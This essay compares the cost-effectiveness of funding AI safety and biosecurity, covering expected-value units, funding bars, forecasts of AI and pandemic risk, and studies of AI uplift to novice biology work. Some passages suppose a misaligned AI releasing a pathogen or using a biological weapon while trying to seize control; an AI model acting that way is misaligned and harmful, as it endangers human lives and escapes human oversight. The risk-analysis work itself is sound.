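# Comparing the cost-effectiveness of AI safety and biosecurity

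## What does it mean to compare AI safety and biosecurity on one scale?

AI safety and biosecurity both aim to lower the chance of a global catastrophe. People in AI safety look for ways to keep advanced AI systems doing what their developers and users intend, test those systems for dangerous abilities, and propose rules for the companies that build them. People in biosecurity work against pandemics, especially those that could begin with an engineered pathogen. Some of that work is prevention, which aims to stop anyone from making or releasing a dangerous pathogen, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The rest is biodefense, which protects people once the pathogen exists, through measures such as respirators, clean indoor air, early detection, and rapidly developed vaccines and drugs.

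The same donors and governments often fund both AI safety and biosecurity, and they have to decide how to divide their money between them. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, committed $168 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants came to $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 before the post appeared. In both complete years, AI received a little over five dollars for each dollar that went to biosecurity. Arguing for a different ratio requires a reason, and one way to look for one is to put both fields on a single scale, such as risk reduced per dollar.

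### Expected value and the next dollar

Any such scale rests on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A project with a 1% chance of preventing a disaster that would kill a million people saves 10,000 lives in expectation, though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody. Comparisons in this area can hardly use anything else, because nobody can run several copies of the world and see which ones survive, the way a malaria researcher can count deaths in villages with and without bed nets. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review that the charity evaluator SoGive commissioned, discusses substitutes for this kind of direct measurement. An evaluator might count intermediate outputs such as research papers, or compare the people a fellowship barely accepted with those it barely turned away, but would still have to judge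 how much a paper or a fellow matters to the final risk.

A donor also has to distinguish average from marginal cost-effectiveness. Suppose a field has spent $1 billion and removed ten units of risk, at an average of $100 million per unit. Funders tend to take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar usually achieves less (diminishing returns), and the eleventh unit may cost $500 million. Only that marginal cost bears on where the next gift should go. For the same reason, a five-to-one split does not imply that the foundation's staff think AI work is five times as good. A funder who wants the most from a budget moves money between fields until the next dollar does equal good in each, which could happen at almost any split.

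Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the money and what would have happened without it. If a foundation buys a stockpile of respirators that a health ministry would have bought anyway, it has displaced the ministry's money and added little protection, however good the respirators are. A small grant can also achieve more than it could buy directly if it persuades a government to redirect money from something else. Both effects apply to biodefense because governments already spend so much on it.

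Many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity by evidence and calculation, organise these ideas as scale, neglectedness and tractability. The three terms can be exact quantities whose product is marginal cost-effectiveness:

- scale: good done per percent of the problem solved
- tractability: percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources
- neglectedness: percent increase in resources per extra dollar

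When scale, tractability and neglectedness are multiplied, the percentages cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a field that spends $10 million a year and a 0.1% increase for one that spends $1 billion, so neglectedness alone can favour the smaller field by a factor of a hundred. People often score each factor from one to ten and add the scores instead, but the total no longer measures good done per dollar.

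### The units

The usual unit is the basis point, which here means a 0.01% probability of existential catastrophe, either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A smaller unit, the microdoom, is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, so 100 microdooms make one basis point. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the total existential risk from asteroids this century at about one microdoom.

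These are absolute reductions. A programme that removes 1% of a 10% risk removes ten basis points, and one that removes 1% of a 0.1% risk removes a tenth of a basis point.

Some researchers quote basis points of risk removed per billion dollars, and others quote dollars per microdoom. These measures are reciprocals (one basis point per $1 billion is $10 million per microdoom), which causes errors when people take averages. For example, a $1 billion project that is equally likely to remove one basis point or nine removes five in expectation, at $2 million per microdoom. Averaging the two possible costs per microdoom, $10 million and $1.1 million, gives about $5.6 million, nearly three times too high. To avoid this error, researchers can average the risk removed before dividing the project's cost by it.

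An expected number of basis points also doesn't show how likely a project is to succeed. Laura Duffy, in a 2023 report for the research group Rethink Priorities, described one hypothetical project with an 81% chance of lowering existential risk and another with an 11% chance of lowering it by about ten times as much. Their expected results are almost the same, at 7.2 and 6.9 basis points per $1 billion, but a donor who dislikes the risk of achieving nothing would prefer the first.

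Basis points and microdooms leave out every disaster from which humanity recovers. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* uses a broader category, global catastrophic risk, which covers any event that could severely harm people worldwide, including a pandemic that collapses the world economy. On the narrower scale, such a pandemic scores zero unless it also ruins humanity's long-run prospects. This omission probably understates biosecurity's value more than AI safety's, since respirators and early detection also help in ordinary pandemics.

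A price per microdoom can be converted into dollars per life, a more familiar measure. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing all of them is 8,300 expected deaths. At a price of $10 million per microdoom, or $1 billion per basis point, that is about $1,200 per life. This calculation counts only people alive today. It also assumes that every existential catastrophe kills everyone, which makes the figure somewhat too low, because a permanent worldwide dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe and might leave most people alive.

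The SoGive review puts the lowest cost of saving a life through global health at about $5,000. At that price, reducing existential risk by one basis point, which is worth 830,000 present lives, would be worth up to about $4.2 billion. So a donor who cares only about people now alive could still prefer work on existential risk if the estimate of $1 billion per basis point is right, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

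Counting life-years instead of lives takes into account how much life each death would cut off. If the average person has forty years left, $1,200 per life is $30 per life-year. Duffy counted everyone who will live in the next 120 to 180 years and found that a project which removes 1.5 basis points of risk per $1 billion does about ten times as much good per dollar as the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets. This method still leaves out everyone beyond the chosen horizon, and choosing the horizon is a moral decision.

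Governments mostly work with net benefit: they put a dollar value on the deaths avoided and subtract the cost. American agencies use a value of a statistical life of about $10 million, the sum they are willing to spend to prevent one expected death. One microdoom is about 340 expected deaths among some 340 million Americans, so removing it is worth $3.4 billion, counting only Americans. That far exceeds a cost of $10 million, and the benefit would still be much larger than the cost at $200 million. The test can show whether a government should spend anything at all, but so many projects pass it that it gives little help in choosing between two. It also leaves out foreigners and later generations.

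These units make it easy to confuse what a thing is worth with what one should pay for it. The review for SoGive separates three questions that people have answered with the same kind of dollar figure: how much saving the world is worth, with each life at its full value; how much a donor could pay before global health became the better buy; and how cheaply the best available projects reduce risk. The reviewer once estimated that a good pair of headphones brought him at least $6,000 of benefit, but he would not pay that much because excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, AI safety and biosecurity may both be worth trillions, but a donor choosing between them needs to know how much it costs to reduce risk through each.

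### Funding bars and the "last dollar"

A funder who sees many projects over many years needs a funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it still makes a grant. Global health has an explicit one. GiveWell (2025), which recommends global health programmes to donors, set its bar in November 2025 at eight times a benchmark originally based on cash transfers to poor households.

The best-known attempt at a comparable number for catastrophic risk comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, who described it in January 2021 in 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. The reasoning starts from the last dollar a foundation will ever give, which will do the least good if returns diminish. A dollar spent today can't be spent then, so the foundation should fund everything that would do more good per dollar than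 that last one and save the rest.

To put a value on that last dollar, Cotra wanted a project that could usefully spend billions. In global health, GiveDirectly can do this because it gives cash to very poor people, and there are so many of them that the billionth dollar does nearly as much good as the first. Cotra and her colleagues looked for a counterpart to GiveDirectly in biosecurity because bioscience is expensive and already employs many people, whereas AI safety in 2021 was so small that it was unclear whom to pay. They chose research to cut the time needed for a medical response to a new pathogen from between several months and a year to a month or a few weeks. The money would fund work such as broad-spectrum vaccines, stockpiles and rapid detection.

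Cotra's estimate assumes that the world would eventually get this ability anyway, so the money only makes it arrive sooner. If it arrives in 2040 instead of 2041, the gain is some fraction of one year's existential risk from pathogens. The estimate was roughly $200 trillion per world saved. A whole world is 10,000 basis points, so that is $20 billion per basis point, $200 million per microdoom, or about $24,000 per present life. Cotra considers saving the world for less than two years of its economic output a good deal. But the cost per present life is nearly five times what GiveWell-style charities need to save one, so the last dollar beats global health only if future generations are given some weight.

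The $20 billion figure is a lower bound on the value of a very large budget, and shouldn't be read as the typical cost of biosecurity. Cotra called the estimate conservative, chose the project for how much money it could absorb, and said that AI work looked more cost-effective at the time. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread from the same month, Cotra (2021) said she had moved on to the corresponding question of how much risk reduction the last dollar could buy in AI. In the interview, she had described the plan as looking for ten projects that could each absorb a tenth of the money.

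Ten months later Linch Zhang, a researcher in effective altruism, asked the movement's online forum directly: *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021) reduction in existential risk? Zhang's own answer was a sliding scale. At $100 million per basis point, with a robust estimate behind it, he would fund the work. At $300 million he leaned towards funding if the grant was urgent. At $1 billion he leaned weakly against but thought seed money and research worthwhile, and far above $10 billion he would decline, with exceptions for plans of enormous scale or clarity. (He counted as existential any catastrophe that permanently cost more than half of the future's potential value, a slightly different line from the usual one.)

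When asked how he reached his estimate, Zhang said he had worked backwards from one project, which he declined to name. People had gone from rejecting that project to supporting it within a few years, without important new evidence. He then adjusted for his own optimism and for money that might arrive later. A friend of his had divided all the available funds by all the remaining risk, applied a discount because marginal projects are worse than average ones, and got a slightly lower figure. In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that his figures were off the cuff, that the true price was more likely to be higher than lower, and that he worried about other people building on them.

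Duffy cites an estimate by the forecaster Eli Lifland that work on existential and other global catastrophic risks saves a present life for every $125 to $1,250 spent. That converts to about $100 million to $1 billion per basis point of risk reduced, which is nearly the same as Zhang's range. But Duffy describes Lifland's inputs as rough and commonly assumed, so the two estimates may agree because they rest on the same guesses.

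The SoGive review used first principles to try to set lower and upper limits on the cost of reducing existential risk. The lower limit, about $5.4 million per basis point, assumes that the people who fund this work spend everything they have and eliminate all existential risk. A project at that price would be very attractive. The upper limit, about $3 billion per basis point, assumes an emergency programme that employs 10 to 100 million workers for 5 to 50 years and cuts risk from 100% to zero. Both limits are averages over a hypothetical elimination of all risk, so neither gives the cost of the next project. They are more useful for catching absurd claims. Cotra's estimate for the last dollar is well above the central value of the upper limit but within its stated range of $400 million to $23 billion.

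| Source and meaning | Per basis point | Per microdoom | Per present life |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, lower limit | $5.4 million | $54,000 | $6.50 |
| Zhang, would fund | $100 million | $1 million | $120 |
| Zhang, leans against for now | $1 billion | $10 million | $1,200 |
| *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, upper limit | $3 billion | $30 million | $3,600 |
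| Cotra's last dollar, in 80,000 Hours | $20 billion | $200 million | $24,000 |

The per-life column uses today's population of 8.3 billion. The costs in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of nearly 4,000, and no row is based on a measured reduction in risk.

Open Philanthropy used none of these numbers when it had to reset its funding bar. In late 2022 it paused most new grants in this area after a fall in Meta's share price shrank its assets and the funders associated with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes how the foundation set the new bar. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive, and his team leads ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months by asking which of any two they would keep if they could make only one. They sorted the list into tiers and, as a guide,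 worked out what annual spending would use up the capital in 20 to 50 years. Then, with a good deal of intuition, they chose a cut-off that kept spending well below that level. Spending could roughly double before it would be on pace to exhaust the capital within about 20 years. About 40% of the earlier grant money cleared the new bar outright, or about 70% including a tier that the foundation would fund under certain conditions.

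Karnofsky agreed that estimating each grant's value per dollar would be the better method in theory. But when he and others tried it, he did not find the results believable enough to override informal judgement. This counts seriously against the whole exercise, because he had good reason to want it to work. He thought the method would need far more time than anyone had yet put in, but he did not call it hopeless.

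The episode also shows how quickly a bar goes out of date. Open Philanthropy (2023) reported that the same market decline had led it to adjust its bar for global health. The foundation's yearly AI commitments have since grown to about six times their 2024 level, so the bars of 2021 and 2023 are weak evidence of what it would fund now.

### The master formula

Nearly every estimate of this kind, for either field, has the same skeleton:

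**risk reduced per dollar = (risk × share removed × probability that the spending is additional) ÷ cost**

Zhang gave a small example using Ord's one-in-a-million estimate of asteroid risk. If $100,000 would remove a tenth of that risk, the project would avert a tenth of a microdoom, at a cost of $1 million per microdoom. Zhang assumed that nobody else would do the work. If a space agency had a 75% chance of doing it anyway, the spending would have only a 25% chance of being additional, and the cost would rise to $4 million per microdoom.

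Cotra's estimate has the same form, with one year's pathogen risk as the first term. In the interview she spoke only of billions of dollars for a small fraction of the world, so the inputs here are invented. If the programme costs $5 billion and removes half of one year's risk, that year's risk must be 50 microdooms, or one in 20,000, for the price to be $20 billion per basis point. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is a tenth of that would estimate $200 billion per basis point for the same programme.

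Cost is usually the only one of the four inputs that a funder can take directly from a budget. The size of the risk is a forecast. The share of the risk that the work removes is mostly a judgement, and it can be negative if the work backfires. The probability that the spending is additional is a guess about what other people would have done, sometimes guided by history. Errors in these three estimates multiply, so if each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the answer could be off by a factor of 27. Even if the errors are independent and partly cancel, a typical error is still about sevenfold.

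Comparing the two fields is easier in one respect than estimating the cost-effectiveness of either alone. The value of the world cancels when the formula for AI safety is divided by the formula for biosecurity, so two donors who disagree strongly about future generations can still agree on the ranking, as long as both regard an AI catastrophe and a biological one as equally bad. This works only if nothing but existential catastrophe counts. A pandemic that killed 100 million people but left civilisation standing would add nothing to either field's estimate, so a donor who wants to include those deaths has to count lives.

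## How large are the two risks, and where does an AI-assisted pandemic count?

Every estimate of risk reduced per dollar starts from the size of the risk. The best-known figures for AI and biology come from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, meaning AI systems with goals their makers did not intend, and at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. These are personal judgements, and Ord asked readers to treat them as showing only the right order of magnitude (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*). In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord called the picture mixed for both risks and gave no new numbers. He noted that Covid vaccines had arrived within a year, but that language models might help would-be attackers. He also said governments had started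 to take AI risk seriously, but AI companies were racing harder.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger group in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts). Participants wrote down their reasons, argued in teams and revised their answers. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so the organisers rewarded people for correctly predicting one another's answers. Rose Hadshar summarised the results on AI, and Bridget Williams summarised those on biology.

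The organisers feared that open discussion of deadly pathogens might produce dangerous information, so they put questions about them in separate surveys before and after the tournament, with no written reasons and no debate. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey. The organisers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, and they think these experts probably worry more than the field as a whole.

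An informal 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom covered both risks. In August 2025 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme, told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of human extinction from biology within our lifetimes at 1–3%.

| Source | Outcome and time span | AI | Biology | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2.05% | 2.4 |
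| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within about 100 years | 10% | 3.3% | 3 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 3% | 1.01% | 3 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.012% | 32 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| Snyder-Beattie, 2025 | Extinction within our lifetimes | none given | 1–3% | |

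The tournament rows show group medians. The experts are AI specialists in the AI column and biorisk specialists in the biology column. The superforecasters' biology figures are the sum of their medians for engineered and natural pathogens.

### Why the ratio varies so much

The highest and lowest ratios in the table come from the same superforecasters. They thought AI and pathogens about equally likely to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI 32 times as likely to kill nearly everyone. Dividing their extinction figures by their catastrophe figures gives a rough estimate of how often they expected a catastrophe to end in extinction, which is about 18% of the time for AI and less than 1% for pathogens. A donor who wants to prevent mass death could therefore take these forecasts as a reason to treat the two fields alike, but they would give a donor who counts only extinction a strong reason to favour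 AI safety.

Ord's figures cover more than extinction. This probably raises his pandemic estimate more than his AI estimate, because a pandemic is more likely to leave survivors than an AI catastrophe is.

The choice of forecaster matters as much as the definition. AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at eight times the superforecasters' figure, and for extinction from biology, biorisk specialists were 84 times higher. Using the specialists' figures therefore lowers the ratio of AI risk to biological risk from 32 to 3. But each group of specialists was judging its own subject, and people may enter a field because they already fear the risk.

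Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument moved neither the superforecasters nor the experts much. The superforecasters have the better record, but mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a year or two. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers also gave lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%. This is weak evidence that the lower numbers are right, because superforecasters outscored the experts by being better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often talk to one another.

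The AI figures also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament closed. In a survey afterwards, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Anyone who has since become more confident that such systems are coming has reason to raise the tournament's AI figures, perhaps by a factor of three or four.

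Some of the disagreement over AI is about when harm would come and what counts as harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people worried about it. The two groups' estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI differed by about 20 percentage points. On the broader question of whether AI would severely damage humanity within the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

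### Could a pathogen end humanity?

For biology, the main dispute is whether a pandemic could destroy humanity at all. Sceptics can point out that tournament teams found no case of a non-state group killing even 1,000 people with a biological weapon. Many participants also doubted that states would want such weapons, which are expensive and can't be aimed. Few people who could make a biological weapon seem to want one. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published in early 2026, notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

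The philosopher David Thorstad has applied this kind of doubt to the published numbers. His series *Exaggerating the risks* examines leading estimates of existential risk that he thinks are too high, and part 13 discusses Ord's view of biological risk. It opens with Ord's argument that as biotechnology becomes cheaper, the pool of people able to cause a catastrophe could grow thousands or millions of times larger, until it includes one of the very few who would want to. That is a good reason to expect more attempts, but little evidence that an attempt would succeed and cause a pandemic that ruins humanity for good. A figure of 1 in 30 requires a fair chance of that as well. It would follow, for instance, from a one-in-three chance of a serious attempt this century and a one-in-ten chance that the attempt ends civilisation permanently.

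People who take the risk seriously reply that the record mostly reflects natural disease and older technology. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, Snyder-Beattie attributes more than 99% of the biological risk of extinction to technology and less than 1% to natural disease. Humanity's long survival supports the second figure. If natural causes had a 1-in-100,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, our species would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting 300,000 years. Snyder-Beattie puts natural extinction risk at less than one in a million. He also points out that evolution favours pathogens that spread well rather than ones that kill everyone, whereas a human designer could aim directly at killing.

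The superforecasters partly agree. They attributed about 85% of their very small estimate of extinction risk from biology to engineered pathogens. But for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, they considered natural pathogens a slightly more likely cause, at 1% against 0.8% for engineered ones. Snyder-Beattie applies roughly the same breakdown, with less confidence, to any biological catastrophe that kills more than 100 million people, so he thinks technology accounts for most of the risk at that scale too.

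So we can infer little about engineered threats from a safe past. That doesn't show those threats are large, and a sceptic can fairly ask for a concrete example. Snyder-Beattie most often gives the example of mirror life.

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same form for its DNA and the same form for its proteins. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would use the opposite forms. Immune systems have adapted to ordinary molecules and might fail to recognise it. It might infect people, many animals and perhaps plants, and it might persist in soil and dust. That would weaken one of the strongest reasons for doubting that a disease could cause human extinction, which is that people can avoid infection by staying away from each other.

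Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that releasing a mirror organism would have more than a 10% chance of being catastrophic, though not necessarily more than 80%, and stressed that the biology is uncertain. His figure assumes a release, so if there were a 2% chance that anyone ever made and released one, a 10% chance of catastrophe would add only 0.2 percentage points to total risk. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Wiblin in January 2026 that current estimates put mirror organisms at least ten years away, and that some leading biologists fear AI could shorten this.

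Snyder-Beattie agrees with the sceptics more than his 1–3% estimate suggests. He has come to think that biology is unlikely to cause human extinction directly, and he now suspects that most existential biological risk is indirect. A pandemic might kill so many people that the survivors could never rebuild industry, or an AI system might use a biological weapon while trying to seize control. He finds the scenarios that involve AI the hardest to rule out, so it is unclear whether part of his estimate is biological risk or AI risk.

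### The attribution problem

If someone used an AI system to make and release a pandemic pathogen, that would be both AI misuse and a biological attack. If a misaligned AI released the same pathogen on its own, most researchers would call it an AI takeover, but the deaths would still come from a disease. Researchers have no agreed convention for which field should count these cases.

Suppose an analyst thinks humanity faces a 10% risk of existential catastrophe this century, through four routes that don't overlap:

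- an AI catastrophe that involves no pathogen: 7%
- a misaligned AI that releases a pathogen: 1%
- people who use AI to make a pathogen: 1%
- people who make a pathogen without help from AI: 1%

The analyst can sort these into two columns in several ways.

| Rule | AI | Biology | Sum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that involves AI counts as AI | 9% | 1% | 10% | 9 |
| Misuse pandemics count as biology | 8% | 2% | 10% | 4 |
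| All pandemics count as biology | 7% | 3% | 10% | 2.3 |
| Each field counts everything it touches | 9% | 3% | 12% | 3 |

Counting AI-assisted pandemics under biology instead of AI moves one percentage point of risk. This lowers the AI total by about a ninth and doubles the biology total, so the ratio of AI risk to biological risk falls from 9 to 4 even though the analyst's beliefs about the risks haven't changed. Estimates of biological risk depend so heavily on the counting rule because the same shift is always a larger share of the smaller total.

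The last row shows double counting. A biosecurity researcher who includes all pandemics gets 3%, and an AI researcher who includes everything AI does gets 9%. Either figure is reasonable by itself, but adding them gives 12%, which counts the two pandemic routes that involve AI twice.

This could easily happen with the real estimates. Tournament teams listed biological weapons among the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. For engineered pathogens, Williams noticed that experts gave much higher overall risks than superforecasters did, although the two groups gave similar answers on specific routes such as laboratory leaks and attacks by states. One explanation she offers is that the experts were also thinking of routes that no question covered, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

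The superforecasters' numbers allow a crude check for double counting, because the organisers also asked for the total risk from all causes. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, their medians for AI, biology, nuclear weapons and natural disasters such as asteroids add up to about 8%, and their median for the total was 9.05%. Heavy double counting would probably have pushed the sum above the total. The check is weak because medians from separate questions need not add up, and the total also covers causes that no question named.

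Counting AI-assisted pandemics only as AI risk can lead donors to undervalue biosecurity projects. Suppose a stockpile of respirators would cut the risk from every pandemic route by a tenth. In the example, it would remove 0.3 percentage points of risk, or 30 basis points. An analyst who counts everything that involves AI as AI risk, and applies the one-tenth cut only to the biology column, would credit the stockpile with 10 basis points, making it look a third as cost-effective as it is. Donors can avoid this error by listing the pandemic routes and estimating how much of the risk from each one a project would remove.

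The stockpile may well remove a different share of the risk from each route. Wiblin told Moulange that some people who focus on misaligned AI see little use in biodefense, because a system far more intelligent than humanity would find another way to win. If so, the stockpile does not reduce the 1% risk from a misaligned AI releasing a pathogen, and it removes 20 basis points of risk instead of 30. Moulange doubts it would be so easy, because even a superintelligent system would need laboratories, materials and people, and each of these gives defenders a chance to stop it. Wiblin added that if AI improves gradually, better defences might also make an attack less attractive to a misaligned system. How much the stockpile helps against misaligned AI depends on how suddenly AI overtakes human abilities, which nobody has measured.

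### How much does AI help?

Misuse is easier to study because researchers can measure uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do harm that comes from using an AI system. Uplift also suggests a fair way to divide the risk, by attributing to AI only the pandemic risk that would not exist without it.

As late as December 2024, the review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* called the existing studies nascent and often speculative. In 2025, AI systems began to beat specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Human virologists scored 22% on questions chosen from their own areas of expertise, and the best model scored about 45%. The result caused alarm because many people had expected the need for this kind of practical know-how to keep amateurs from making weapons. But a written test doesn't show whether a beginner with a chatbot can do the laboratory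 work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked alone on laboratory tasks that represented the skills an attacker would need. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

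Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference well within chance (P = 0.759). Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. On the one task with enough successes to check, people who used the AI models more did no better than those who used them less.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. The most reasonable reading is that models from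 mid-2025 gave beginners a little help, and that very large uplift was unlikely. The trial is weaker evidence about newer models. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

Moulange thinks the field has paid too much attention to beginners. He expects AI to give the most help to people of intermediate skill, who know enough to use good advice but can't yet do everything themselves. His evidence comes from Anthropic's own trials with PhD-level biologists. By his account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them little uplift, Claude Opus 4 gave them a meaningful amount, and with Claude Opus 4.5 they came close to a threshold Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic designs the trials and sets the threshold, so the trials are weaker evidence than independent ones. But a developer that reports high uplift may have to add costly safeguards, which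 gives it some reason to understate the uplift.

Developers use thresholds like this one to decide when a model needs stronger protection. Transformer reported in early 2026 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 under AI Safety Level 3, a tier of safeguards for models that might help people make weapons, and had judged that the model did not need the next level. Anthropic admitted that it did not know how uplift in an evaluation translates to the real world. In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Crossing a threshold shows that a company considers the danger plausible enough to act on, but that judgment can't be converted into a probability of a pandemic.

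### From uplift to pandemic risk

Researchers have had to ask forecasters for a probability. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the troubleshooting test.

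Most of these experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers now imply a yearly risk of 1.5%.

Later forecasts suggest that people would not stand by that. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of the laboratory trial. The median forecaster greatly overestimated how much AI would help, expecting 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, although o3's test score was already public. It fell to 0.2% after they saw the trial's results, and rose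 to 0.7% when they imagined a future trial in which AI made success five times as likely.

The two surveys had different participants, and the later one also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, AI reached its test scores sooner than forecasters expected, but they were too quick to expect those scores to help beginners in a laboratory. That is a reason to put more weight on 0.2% or 0.3% than on 1.5%, at least for the models of 2025. Moulange is more worried, giving a 1–2% chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026. He considers this consistent with the institute's work, but the institute's question also covers accidents and epidemics in which AI played no part.

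None of these figures can go straight into the formula for existential risk, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far less severe than one that ends civilisation. They must first be multiplied by the chance that the first becomes the second. If that chance were one in a thousand, a yearly risk of 0.3% would amount to three microdooms a year, and 1.5% would amount to fifteen. No forecaster in either survey estimated this chance, and one in a thousand could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

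Williams and colleagues also asked what safeguards would achieve. They told the experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The median forecast of the risk of a large epidemic in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when the experts were also told to suppose that developers kept their models' weights private and guarded the models against misuse, and that the law required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. In these forecasts, AI added 0.95 percentage points of risk, and the measures together removed 0.85 of them.

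A donor might count safeguards on models as AI safety and screening of DNA orders as biosecurity. Each may reduce risk much less if the other is already in place, since an attacker has to get past both. Counting the full 0.85-point reduction in both the AI column and the biosecurity column would give a total reduction larger than the risk AI had added.

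## How is the cost-effectiveness of biodefense estimated?

Some estimates of biodefense's cost-effectiveness measure how much of the whole risk of extinction a very large budget would remove. Others measure how much protection a given sum would buy if spent on one product, such as a respirator. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) contains the best-known estimate of the first kind. Snyder-Beattie now argues mostly from estimates for specific products.

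### Three estimates of extinction risk

Humanity has never gone extinct, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie had no record from which to count. They made three rough estimates instead.

One set of risk estimates came from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey. The median respondent gave a 2% chance (20,000 microdooms) that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance (500 microdooms) that a natural one would.

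Millett and Snyder-Beattie based another estimate on laboratory research with pathogens that could start a pandemic. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in such research in the United States would cause a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse. They then multiplied it by four, assuming that American laboratories do a quarter of this research worldwide, and got 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They also assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in existential catastrophe. Over a century, that comes to 1.6 to 80 microdooms.

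Their remaining estimate extrapolates from data on past terrorism and war. The number of people killed in attacks roughly follows a power law, so each tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack rarer by a constant factor, which is about three for chemical and biological terrorism. If this pattern holds for the largest attacks, about one in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people. Assuming one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack this deadly leads to extinction, the risk is 140 microdooms a century. A similar calculation for biological weapons in wars gives 50.

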